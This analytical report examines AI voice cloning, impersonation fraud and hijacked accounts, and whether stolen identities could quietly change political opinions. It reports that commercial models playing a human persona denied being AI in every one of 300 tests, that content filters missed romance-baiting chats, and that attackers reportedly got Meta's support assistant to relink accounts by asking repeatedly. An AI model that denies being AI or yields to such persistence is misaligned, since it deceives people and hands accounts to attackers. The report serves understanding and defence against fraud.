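Most of these clips were ordinary sentences or interview answers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the opening lines of scam calls about a bank account, a tax bill, a lottery and a prize. Twenty-two Americans heard 16 clips, half read by two men and half by two stock AI voices. They judged 37.5% correctly, and their d′, a measure of how well they could tell human voices from AI ones, was close to zero.

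Bhatti and colleagues describe the 37.5% score as worse than guessing, but participants could also answer "unsure", which counted as a mistake. Someone who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed at random otherwise would also score 37.5%. The near-zero sensitivity is therefore the better summary of how participants did.

Many participants took pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker. This helped the AI voices, because the researchers had written the same "ums" into the script for both kinds of voice. The only human readers were two men, so the result depends heavily on how they sounded, and they may have sounded unnatural reading the "ums" aloud. The experiment suggests that hesitation is a poor test of whether a caller is human. But it used generic voices rather than clones, so it doesn't show whether Ruth would recognise Daniel.

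People are often doing something else while on the phone. Gohsen and colleagues played clips of the four newsreaders and their clones to 30 volunteers, who had first heard a short sample of each real voice. The volunteers were right 68% of the time when they only listened, and 66% of the time when they also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button each time a 3 followed a 1. That difference could easily be due to chance.

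The extra task, watching digits, may have been too easy to matter, since only 11 of the 30 volunteers found listening alone easier. It was also very different from hearing that one's brother has had an accident. In a second experiment, the volunteers heard the voices over news footage that didn't show the speaker, and their accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that the footage may have helped them concentrate, but the volunteers had also had more practice by then.

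### Would Ruth know her brother's voice?

Even the public figures in Tang and Groh's study were mostly strangers to the listeners. In 78% of trials, the listener didn't pick the speaker's name from a list of four.

People seem to process familiar voices differently from unfamiliar ones. They can draw on a memory of a familiar voice built up over many occasions, but have to compare the sounds directly when hearing two unfamiliar voices. Tang and Groh cite earlier studies in which people who knew a speaker were less likely to mistake two recordings of that speaker for two different people.

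Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that clones of strangers' voices can sound as real as recordings of humans. However, they had cut breaths and hesitations from every clip, which removed some signs of a human speaker. Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* that listeners have a fairly robust memory of voices they know and can detect small deviations in melody, timing and accent. A clone of someone close may therefore be less convincing.

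A better memory of Daniel's voice could help Ruth detect a clone or make her more likely to accept one. She knows how his sentences rise and fall, so she may notice if a clone's differ. But she also recognises him when he has a cold, is shouting over traffic or has just woken up, and the same tolerance could lead her to accept a clone that is slightly off. Recognising a voice also doesn't establish that it is genuine, since people recognise a politician's voice at once in a good radio impression, even though they know an impressionist is speaking.

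The few tests with clones of known people don't settle which effect is stronger. Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom the participants knew, according to Gohsen and colleagues' review. Participants identified the clone correctly in only 37% of cases, compared with 60% to 80% in many studies of strangers' voices. They could also answer "no idea", which may have lowered the figure, but the result doesn't suggest that knowing the professor protected them.

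Kuch and colleagues ran two studies to test whether listeners apply their opinion of a person to a character that speaks in that person's voice. They cloned a lecturer's voice for 17 of the lecturer's students, and the voices of two online content creators for 65 members of their online communities. In each study, an animated character spoke the same words once in the known voice and once in an unknown one, and participants rated the character's personality.

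Participants in the online study often recognised the creator's voice but remarked that it wasn't quite right. Using the creator's voice did not bring their ratings of the character's trustworthiness significantly closer to their ratings of the real creator. This suggests that a familiar voice alone transfers little of the trust people have in its owner. But participants could see that the speaker was an animated character with a stiff face, and they had no reason to believe that the creator was really there. The study therefore can't show how much Ruth would trust a caller she believed was Daniel. Kuch and colleagues add that the results might differ for family members and close friends.

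In *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2025) studied phone scams closer to Ruth's situation. The calls used cloned voices of people the recipients knew and caller IDs the recipients trusted. Kuch and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that a familiar voice in an emotional call can persuade despite technical flaws.

### How good would her ear have to be?

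In most listening experiments, a large share of the clips are fake and a wrong answer has no consequences. Ruth's phone shows Daniel's name many times a year, and she can't suspect a fake every time, so she has to set a high threshold for doubting him. The table shows what share of clones she would catch, depending on how often she is willing to doubt a genuine call. The d′ values of 2 and 3 are invented to show the effect if knowing Daniel made her much better at telling his voice from a clone.

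| Sensitivity (d′) | Clones caught if she doubts 1% of genuine calls | Clones caught if she doubts 10% of genuine calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92, as in the 2026 game | 8% | 36% |
| 2 | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% |

If she were as good as the average player at telling clones from real voices, she would miss more than nine clones in ten unless she was prepared to doubt her real brother more often. Even with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, more than twice the average player's, she would miss most of them.

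Ruth could also lose some of the advantage of knowing him on a real call. Barrington and colleagues' participants did worse with shorter clips, and a caller who says only a few words gives Ruth little to compare with her memory. Ordinary phone lines cut off the higher frequencies of speech, and she can blame a bad connection for anything that still sounds odd. The study's participants, by contrast, heard clean audio files and gave the voices their full attention.

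Stress could make it harder for Ruth to detect a clone of Daniel's voice. Fear changes how people sound, so a clone of him sobbing doesn't have to match his usual voice. She may also be too alarmed to think about how the caller sounds. Fraudsters who pose as relatives in an emergency can exploit both effects.

Someone who wants to change Ruth's mind about the water company doesn't have these advantages. Daniel would have no reason to sound upset in a call about pipes and prices, and the argument would take several minutes, during which Ruth could ask a question about their mother. The impostor would probably do better to send a voice message, which can be short and which Ruth can't interrupt.

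If he also controls Daniel's account, the message will arrive in the usual chat, which may still contain Daniel's genuine voice messages. Ruth could compare it with an old one, but participants in Barrington and colleagues' study also compared a real clip with a clone, and the median participant accepted 83% of the clones.

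## What do fraud records show about criminals posing as relatives, colleagues and officials?

In official American records, scams involving AI account for a small share of reported fraud losses, and scams using cloned voices of relatives account for a tiny share. Criminals who pose as colleagues or suppliers take far more money, and their victims rarely mention AI. But the records depend on what victims noticed, and victims seldom learn whether AI produced the voice they heard or the messages they read.

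### What the FBI counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) mention AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, whether or not it involves a trusted contact. Most of the money lost in these complaints doesn't involve one. Investment scams, which often use fake celebrity videos or machine-written chats with strangers, account for 71% of the AI-related losses. The table compares these scams with the categories in which criminals are more likely to pose as someone the victim knows or obeys.

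| FBI category | Complaints | Share that mention AI | Losses | Share of losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 6.0% | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 2.7% | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 0.8% | $798 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 2.0% | $122 million | 2.4% |

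In business email compromise, criminals typically take over or imitate the account of an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. It caused the largest losses of any fraud in the table that relies on an existing relationship, and 99.5% of the complaints about it don't mention AI. The confidence and romance category is harder to interpret because it combines months-long romance scams by strangers with brief calls from people posing as a grandson.

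The FBI does give a separate figure for "distress" scams, in which criminals use a cloned voice to imitate a loved one in trouble. Victims claimed losses of just over $5 million, or about one dollar in every 4,000 that people reported losing. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US*, an entry in an international database of AI incidents, puts losses to cloned voices of loved ones at "hundreds of millions". The FBI's breakdown doesn't support that. Some cloned voices may be filed under extortion or business email compromise, but the AI-related losses in the last four rows of the table come to less than $60 million altogether. (The category figures are minimums, because about 8,900 of the AI-related complaints, with $95 million in losses, appear under no crime type.)

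The FBI's count of AI-related complaints can miss scams that used AI and include scams that didn't. According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told The Register, a technology news site, that it relies on complainants' statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher. The count leaves out an investor who chats with a language model for months without suspecting it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how far AI was involved. But a parent who has heard a stranger sobbing and later reads about voice cloning may well report a cloned voice when there was none. So the count probably misses a lot of machine-written text, while for voices it could be too high or too low.

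Many victims also never report their losses. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) describes how the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this. The group raised the FBI's total about sevenfold, to $148 billion, and the AI-related losses to $6.3 billion. Both figures grew by about the same factor, so AI's share stayed at roughly 4%. The adjustment doesn't account for victims who file a complaint without knowing that AI was involved.

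Companies that sell fraud protection often report that deepfake attacks have risen by several hundred or several thousand percent. These figures can't replace the official count, because a growth rate doesn't show the number of cases. An increase from 5 cases to 100 is a rise of 1,900%, as is an increase from 5,000 to 100,000. A vendor also has data only on its own customers, and it may catch more fakes only because it has improved its detector or signed up more banks. The FBI did not label cases as AI-related before 2025, so its figures can't yet show a trend.

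### What the FTC counts

In 2025, people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors, a broad category in the records of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Reported losses to all kinds of fraud were about $16 billion, and nearly one fraud report in three was about an impostor (FTC, 2026).

Many of these impostors posed as institutions rather than as anyone the victim knew. Fake businesses, especially banks, took nearly $1 billion, and fake government agencies took about $920 million. An FTC (2026) consumer alert attributes part of a 40% rise in reports of government impostors to texts about unpaid road tolls. The remaining $1.6 billion or so includes losses to romance scams and to people posing as relatives or friends.

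*Top Scams of 2025* (2026), a much smaller count from the consumer site Fraud.org, separates family and friend impostors from friendship and romance swindles. The impostors rank eighth, with 1.6% of complaints and a median loss of $434, compared with $15,000 for the swindles. The figures are based on roughly 1,400 complaints, so the 1.6% is about two dozen complaints.

Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five people who told the FTC about an impostor had lost no money, and that the median loss among the rest was $700. Nobody can calculate how often impostors succeed from either agency's records, because the total number of attempts is unknown. Most people who recognise a fake toll message delete it without telling anyone, and some people who lose their savings are too ashamed to report it.

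The two agencies' totals shouldn't be added together either, because one complaint may appear in both. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

### Arup's video call

Individual cases show how criminals used a false identity, though accounts of even well-known cases mix established facts with guesses. In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, and afterwards made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million). A later check with head office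 revealed the fraud.

Arup confirmed that the criminals had impersonated people using fake voices and images, and said that nobody had compromised its internal systems. Hong Kong police believed the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings, and said that the employee hardly interacted with the other participants beyond a self-introduction. If so, the fakes didn't have to answer questions, and the number of familiar faces may have mattered more than how well any one of them could hold a conversation.

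The loss from this one call is not far below the $30 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in the US in 2025, so one large case could nearly double the total for a year.

### Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio

In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that someone had contacted senators, governors and business executives while posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The messages and calls did not come from her number. Some recipients heard a voice that sounded like hers, and officials suspected it was generated with AI. The impostor asked one member of Congress for a list of people the president might pardon, and asked someone else for a cash transfer. Some recipients grew suspicious when the caller asked about things Wiles should have known.

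Wiles reportedly told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone, which would explain how the impostor got private numbers. This was therefore impersonation, perhaps aided by an earlier theft of those contacts. The published accounts establish that an impostor contacted people in her name, but not that her contacts were stolen or her voice was cloned.

Two months later the Washington Post described a State Department cable about someone posing as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor had opened a new Signal account with a display name that looked like Rubio's official email address, and used it to contact at least five people, including three foreign ministers, leaving voice messages for at least two. According to the cable, the impostor had used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing. Officials told reporters that the attempts were unsophisticated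 and had failed.

The FBI had warned of such a campaign since that spring, but ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones to impersonate US* noted in May that the bureau had not named the officials, so it is unclear whether the same people were behind both cases. The cable suggested that the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. Neither case shows any sign of an attempt to change a politician's opinion.

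### Drica Moraes

The 2026 case of the Brazilian actress Drica Moraes comes closest to Ruth's situation because it apparently combined a hijacked channel with a fake voice. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Voice Used in Scam Targeting Drica Moraes' Contacts*, criminals "cloned" her phone and sent her WhatsApp contacts AI-generated voice messages asking for money and personal information. Moraes then publicly warned her followers.

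The public warning is the best-supported part of this entry, which is a machine-written summary of press coverage. "Cloning" a phone can mean taking over its number or messaging account, but people also use the word loosely for setting up a new account with a stolen photo. The criminals therefore probably used takeover, but may have used impersonation instead. The summary contains no evidence that the voice was synthetic and no record of whether anyone paid.

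### A false kidnapping in Martinez

The best-documented case of a criminal posing as a relative took place in Martinez, California, on 14 May 2026. Del Mastro (2026) describes it in *The Worst Day of My Life*, her written testimony to the US Senate's committee on ageing. A man called from an unknown number, said he had her daughter and asked whether her daughter had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard a woman crying and apologising in what she was certain was her daughter's voice. The man claimed that the daughter had witnessed a drug deal, and demanded $20,000.

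He kept Deborah Del Mastro on the line for more than five hours, mostly forbade her to speak to anyone else and sent her from shop to shop to wire money to Mexico. About four hours in, after she and her husband had made several payments, she heard the voice again, apologizing and saying "I love you". The couple sent $5,400 altogether. When the man said he had released the daughter outside a supermarket, Del Mastro phoned her and found she was at work.

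The call, the payments and the daughter's safety are well established, but the use of a cloned voice is not. Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI to mimic daughter's*, reported for a local television station that the scammers had used AI, although the police were still investigating. Two days later, Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) called the AI "suspected". The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads to Financial Loss* then recorded the use of AI as fact. Neither Quigley nor the mother, Del Mastro, mentions a recording that anyone could test. Del Mastro wrote on her fundraising page, *Support for Deborah and Paul After a Terrifying Scam*, that she had no idea how the caller had connected her to her daughter's voice.

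The voice could plausibly have been a clone, since a few seconds of speech from social media might have been enough to make one. But criminals ran false kidnappings long before voice cloning, using an accomplice who screamed or sobbed. The opening question about panic attacks would have helped either way, because it gave Del Mastro a reason to expect that her daughter would not sound like herself. In both cases, the criminals impersonated her daughter by phone and did not need her daughter's account.

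### Where the work goes in romance-baiting

The largest fraud in the FBI's figures involves invented strangers rather than trusted contacts. In romance-baiting, scammers befriend someone online, build trust over weeks or months, and then lead the victim to a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026). Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

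The work has three stages, which the researchers call Hook, Line and Sinker. Workers first send many opening messages, such as a text supposedly sent to the wrong number, and drop people who seem poor or sceptical. They chat with the rest every day, following scripts. Once a victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to a senior specialist who extracts the money. The scripts and the handover were common to the operations the researchers studied. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages.

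The scammers spend much of this labour building the trust that an intruder in Daniel's account would already have. But they can give their persona any job, history or opinions that suit the victim, which the intruder can't do.

In all 34 interviews that covered AI, from late 2024 onwards, insiders reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to draft replies from pasted conversations, translate messages and polish their tone. In fewer than 35% of the interviews, insiders described further automation, such as machine-written openers or one worker using a model to handle several victims at once. No insider reported a scam that ran without people. Insiders named cost as the main obstacle, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for model access. That may have changed since.

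These interviews also give reason to think the FBI's figure for AI use in investment fraud is too low. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia. The people interviewed aren't a random sample of workers there, but if daily use of ChatGPT is anywhere near as common as they report, language models played a part in far more than the 7.3% of investment losses labelled as involving AI.

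### Can a model build trust by itself?

Gressel and colleagues tested this with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but only one was, a trained member of the university's staff. The other was a program built on two commercial models and given an invented life story. It waited before answering, split long replies into several messages, added typing errors and restarted conversations that had gone quiet.

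The volunteers trusted the program more than the human. The difference was statistically significant for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and overall trust (p = 0.007), but not for reliability (p = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

The trust result is stronger evidence than the app result. The two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, and ten against four is a small difference. On a standard two-sided paired test, that difference would be statistically significant only if all four people who obeyed the human had also obeyed the program. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would beat an experienced scammer. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so it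 also can't show whether a model would keep a stranger interested after the first message.

Some serious mistakes did not expose the program. When it forgot a volunteer's name, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to avoid suspicion. Yet after the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI system, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so there must have been detectable differences that hardly anyone acted on until they had a reason to look.

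Safeguards did little to stop the program. Three commercial models instructed to play its human persona denied being AI in all 300 tests. The researchers also ran 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations through three content filters, which have nothing to detect in friendly conversation. One filter that caught 98% of tax scams flagged 2% of the romance-baiting conversations, and all of those flags were false alarms about harmless remarks.

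### From fraud to persuasion

Fraud cases show that people under pressure will act on a false identity, sometimes at great cost, but not that their opinions change. The Arup employee's job already included making transfers, and Del Mastro already valued her daughter's life above her savings. In both cases, as in the loan requests from the stolen WhatsApp account in Singapore, the victims had to believe the lie only until the money had gone.

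Pressure also kept the victims from checking. The Arup message demanded secrecy, and the caller in Martinez listened to every word his victim said for an afternoon. Someone who wants Ruth's vote can't keep up that pressure until polling day, so she would have time to check.

Romance-baiting is a closer comparison, because over several weeks its victims come to believe that a person cares about them and that an investment is sound, and they act on those beliefs repeatedly. But the scammers pursue only people who pass their screening for money, loneliness and lack of suspicion. A campaign about a local vote could be selective too, but it would need many more of its targets to respond, including some who are neither lonely nor trusting.

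Fraud victims usually find out, because they notice the missing money or learn that the daughter who seemed to be calling was actually at work. If a message from someone posing as Daniel changes Ruth's vote, she loses nothing that she would notice. She might never mention the message to him, and would then have no reason to file a complaint, so the lack of such cases in fraud records is weak evidence that they are rare.

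## Have stolen or imitated identities been used to change political opinions?

Hackers, a political consultant and a group linked to the government of Belarus have used stolen or imitated identities for political ends. In none of the known cases did anyone measure whether people changed their minds. Most of the senders broadcast from a public figure's account, often with content so crude that it was obviously fake. There are few public records of private messages like the one Ruth received, either because few people send them or because few people discover them.

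### A false news flash and a false president

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account, which had nearly two million followers, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility. The AP and the White House denied the story within minutes. By then the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen by almost 1%, reducing their combined value by about $136 billion. The index recovered almost at once.

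The measured fall in share prices doesn't show how many people believed the tweet. Some of the selling probably came from programs that trade on headlines, and a trader who doubted the news might still have sold because he expected others to. The tweet was also a claim about an event, which a denial could settle, whereas Daniel's denial that he wrote to Ruth would leave open whether the town should sell its water company.

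The best-known political use of a voice clone came two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024. Voters received automated calls in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. The state attorney general's office publicly called the calls fake the next day, and the attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 of them. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, and in 2025 a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

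Biden won the primary easily, and the calls could have reduced turnout without noticeably changing the result. If they kept one recipient in a hundred at home, between 50 and 250 fewer people voted. Researchers with the call records could have compared turnout among the people called with turnout among similar voters, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. It would also not have measured whether the calls changed people's opinions of Biden.

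### Ghostwriter and the Polish politicians

Ghostwriter is the longest-running of these operations. The American cybersecurity company Mandiant named the campaign in 2020, but it had been spreading fabricated news in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland since at least 2016. At first the hackers mostly planted false articles on real news sites and promoted them with forged emails and blog posts by invented authors. In late 2020 they began to use politicians' own social media accounts heavily. Mandiant's *Ghostwriter Update* describes five such operations in Poland within three months.

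| Date | Account | What the hackers posted |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2020 | Joanna Borowiak, member of parliament (Twitter) | An insult calling pro-choice activists drug addicts, prostitutes and child killers |
| 19 November 2020 | Marcin Duszek, member of parliament (Facebook) | Private photos of a woman, introduced as his new secretary |
| 15 December 2020 | Marlena Maląg, family minister (Facebook) | Racial slurs against women protesting over abortion laws |
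| 12 January 2021 | Iwona Michałek, deputy minister (Twitter) | A false announcement that she was breaking with the ruling party, PiS, with a cartoon of its leader in prison |
| 18 January 2021 | Marek Suski, member of parliament (Twitter), and Ewa Szarzyńska, local politician (Twitter and Instagram) | Compromising photos of a woman who closely resembled Szarzyńska |

Mandiant believes the hackers first got into the politicians' email accounts and used them to get the social media logins. The politicians all said someone had broken into their accounts, and Polish media reported the break-ins the same day or the next.

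These posts used a known name very differently from the message to Ruth. The hackers wanted people to believe Borowiak had written the insult and to think less of her and her party, not to adopt her supposed view of the protesters. Her account only had to make the post look authentic, whether or not readers trusted her judgement.

Another operation that October relied more on the politicians' credibility. The hackers used the accounts of Borowiak, Duszek and a former member of parliament to share a fabricated article claiming that NATO was preparing for a war with Russia on Polish, Latvian and Lithuanian soil. The article appeared on Borowiak's account three days before the insult, and she said she had been locked out of the account the whole time.

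By February 2021 the hackers were using several stolen identities to support the same story, so a reader who doubted one source could find others that seemed to confirm it. They used a Polish official's Twitter account to allege that a female army officer provided escort services to politicians. A false statement then appeared on the website of the speaker of parliament, and an article on a hacked magazine site covered both. Mandiant suggests that this imitated how a real scandal unfolds.

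A quick denial didn't always convince people. Anna Gielewska, a Polish investigative journalist interviewed for *The Ghostwriter Campaign as a Multi-Vector Information Operation* (2023), recalls that at first people assumed the politicians had been drunk or that the posts were a joke. A politician who really had posted something embarrassing would also blame hackers, so the denial is weak evidence.

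In June 2021, emails from the private mailbox of Michał Dworczyk, who ran the Polish prime minister's office, appeared on the messaging service Telegram. The hackers advertised them through a post on his wife's hijacked account. An EU official interviewed for the 2023 study called the leak very embarrassing for the government. The leak seems to have affected Polish politics more than the invented posts did, but because it exposed a minister's correspondence, its impact is weak evidence of how well a false message persuades.

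After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Ghostwriter targeted people who were not public figures. The Independent's *Hackers breaking into Ukrainian military Facebook accounts* reports that the hackers tried to get into the accounts of dozens of military personnel and used the access to post videos in the owners' names that called on the army to surrender. This comes closer than the Polish cases to exploiting personal trust, because a soldier's Facebook friends presumably include relatives and comrades. But The Washington Times (2022) reports that only a handful of accounts were involved and that Meta stopped them from sharing the videos.

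### From Russia to Belarus

In April 2021 Mandiant linked Ghostwriter to UNC1151, its name for a group of hackers who steal passwords. The group had sent emails solely to spread Ghostwriter's stories, and technical evidence suggested it had broken into the Polish officials' mailboxes around the time of the false posts. Mandiant had high confidence that UNC1151 carried out at least part of the campaign, but did not name a country.

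Poland's security agency attributed the June 2021 leak to a group linked to the Russian state, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian-backed hackers target Polish government officials in hack-and-leak operation*. That September, Germany attributed related hacking to Russian military intelligence.

Two months later, *UNC1151 Assessed with High Confidence to have Links to Belarus* (Roncone, Wahlstrom and colleagues, 2021) reported Mandiant's evidence that the hackers were probably working in Minsk. The researchers had high confidence that the hackers were linked to the Belarusian government and moderate confidence that they were linked to its military. They had only moderate confidence that Belarus sponsored the influence campaign, because they didn't know who wrote its content. They found no direct evidence of Russian involvement but couldn't rule it out.

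The campaign's content also changed in a way that fits Belarusian involvement. Before mid-2020, 22 of the 24 known operations criticised NATO or the presence of allied troops, which would have suited Moscow as well as Minsk. After Belarus's disputed election in August 2020, 16 of 19 attacked the governments of Poland and Lithuania, which had condemned the Belarusian regime's crackdown on protesters. Who benefits is fairly weak evidence by itself, and the public can't check the technical evidence because Mandiant has kept it confidential. *Ghostwriter in the Shell*, from the security company Recorded Future, accepts the link to Belarus but considers Russian involvement likely.

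Roncone and colleagues also noticed that Belarusian state television presented some of Ghostwriter's stories as fact. Some of the intended audience may therefore have been in Belarus, and a survey of Polish voters would have missed any effect there.

### Did Ghostwriter change anyone's mind?

The available figures measure attention, and most are small. In 2018 the hackers hid a false story about a planned NATO attack on Belarus in a Lithuanian news site. By the time the editors found it ten days later, about 200 people had read it and nobody had shared it on Facebook. A forged letter urging Polish soldiers to rebel against American "occupiers" got more attention in April 2020. Links to one site's copy appeared in 54 public Facebook groups and pages and drew about 1,800 interactions, but those would include comments from people mocking the letter.

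*The Ghostwriter Campaign as a Multi-Vector Information Operation* argues that such figures miss the potential effect of many incidents over several years. Reach is also a poor measure when the target is a small group. In September 2019, while Lithuania's president was in New York for meetings with the Jewish community among others, the hackers spread a false story that German soldiers had desecrated a Jewish cemetery in Lithuania. A few influential readers could have done more damage than thousands of ordinary ones. The meetings went ahead, as did a planned deployment of American troops. The incidents may still have had a cumulative effect on public opinion, but nobody has measured it.

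CERT Polska's *UNC1151/Ghostwriter phishing campaign targeting Gmail accounts* (2026) reports that the hackers have been trying intensively to break into Polish Gmail accounts since March 2026. The targets include politicians, journalists and officials, and their relatives and friends. Fake login pages capture the password and any one-time code. The hackers then search the mailbox for contact lists, to choose further targets, and for linked social media accounts to take over.

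This gives them what they would need to persuade someone privately, including a relative's real account and years of correspondence. CERT Polska, Poland's cybersecurity response team, doesn't report that they have used it that way. Going by Ghostwriter's record, they are more likely to want documents they can leak or another account they can post from.

### Meta's support assistant

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts using a much simpler method. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video by pro-Iranian hackers showed how it worked. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear to be near the owner's home town. The attacker then started a password reset and asked Meta's AI support assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password.

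FDD says the attackers persuaded the chatbot by asking repeatedly until it complied. Meta gave a different explanation in its breach notice, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. It said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug elsewhere had stopped the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account. If so, the attackers didn't need to persuade the assistant to break a rule, because no other check would have blocked the request. Meta has since disabled the assistant.

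Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives the number of people affected as 20,225. The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. Most of the attackers' motives are unknown, but some wanted money. Krebs on Security reports that hackers took short account names with a claimed resale value of more than half a million dollars.

The two accounts that carried pro-Iranian posts had very different audiences. The Obama White House account had 2.4 million followers, according to Malaysia's news agency, Bernama (2026). But it was an archive whose last genuine post dated from January 2017, so almost any new post would have looked odd. The hackers posted an AI-generated image with a caption declaring that the White House was under Shiite control. The account of the Space Force's chief master sergeant had just over 1,000 followers, according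 to the Washington Examiner's *Space Force Instagram account hijacked with Iranian propaganda* (2026), but it normally carried updates for enlisted personnel, which made it more suitable for addressing soldiers. The hackers' message there was no subtler. They posted wartime propaganda audio from Vietnam and captions predicting that American troops in the Middle East would meet the same fate as those killed in Vietnam.

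Both takeovers became public on Sunday 31 May, and by Monday Meta had secured the White House account and removed the posts. No one has published data on how many people saw the posts or what those people thought.

The attackers could also read the direct messages of the accounts they took over. Meta's filing gives the number of stolen accounts but not the number of private messages sent from them.

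### Messages in private chats

The clearest case of a political operative writing from someone else's private account was a sales demonstration. In July 2022, undercover reporters posed as intermediaries for a client who wanted to disrupt an African election. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* describes how Tal Hanan, the leader of an Israeli group that called itself Team Jorge, showed them the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi. Itumbi was the digital strategist for William Ruto, who was elected president of Kenya a few weeks later. Hanan opened Itumbi's chat with a Kenyan businessman and sent the businessman the text "11".

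Hanan said he usually waits until the recipient has seen a message, then deletes it to create confusion. This time he mistakenly deleted it only on the sender's side, so the reporters could confirm with the businessman that he had received it. Team Jorge also claimed to have sent false messages to ministers and military commanders. The reporters couldn't confirm that, and the group had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking at least €6 million for the job. The demonstration showed that Hanan could write as Itumbi, but the message he sent, "11", wasn't meant to persuade anyone.

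The Signal campaign and the impersonations of Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio also reached people privately in 2025 and 2026, but the senders seem to have wanted information or access. None of these cases is a documented attempt to change a friend's or relative's political views in a private chat or family group.

### Is quiet persuasion rare, or seldom noticed?

Most known cases would be public posts under either explanation, because journalists, followers and the account's owner can all see them. Perhaps only Ruth will ever see a private argument about water bills.

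Quiet persuasion has probably been rare. Attackers who want to cause a scandal need an audience, and one politician's account reaches more people than hundreds of private ones. Until recently, someone also had to write each personal message by hand. In Google's study of hijacked accounts from the early 2010s, all 200 of the malicious messages examined asked for money or tried to steal a password. But the sample might have missed political arguments, because they wouldn't have looked malicious.

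Ghostwriter's history suggests that investigators could easily miss such messages. Its fakes were public from 2016, but no one connected them into a single campaign until 2020. The 2023 study compares this to "linkage blindness", criminologists' term for the failure of separate police forces to notice that they are investigating crimes by the same offender. Private messages would be even harder to connect, especially if each used different words.

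A rough calculation shows how much could stay hidden. If an intruder writes to ten people from each stolen account, there is an 18% chance, on the figures used earlier for Daniel's friends, that at least one of them tells the owner. Suppose also that half of these owners report the matter, and that one report in ten becomes public as a case of political persuasion. These shares are invented, but together they give the chance that any one account leads to a public case:

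0.18 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.009, or 0.9%

Under these assumptions, a campaign that used 1,000 accounts would almost certainly produce at least one public case, while one that used ten would have about a 91% chance of staying hidden. If no case has ever become public, there have probably been fewer than about 330 such accounts (with 95% confidence), reaching some 3,300 people. That number is negligible in a national election but could be enough to matter in Ruth's town. The limit depends heavily on the share of reports that become public. If only one in a thousand does, the limit rises to about 33,000 accounts.

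The two explanations predict different results from an audit. The provider could take a random sample of people who have recovered stolen accounts, show each of them every message sent from their account while the intruder had access, and ask which ones they didn't write and what those messages were for. The provider would need to keep a record of deleted messages. On an encrypted app, where the provider can't read the messages, researchers would need the account owners or their contacts to supply copies.

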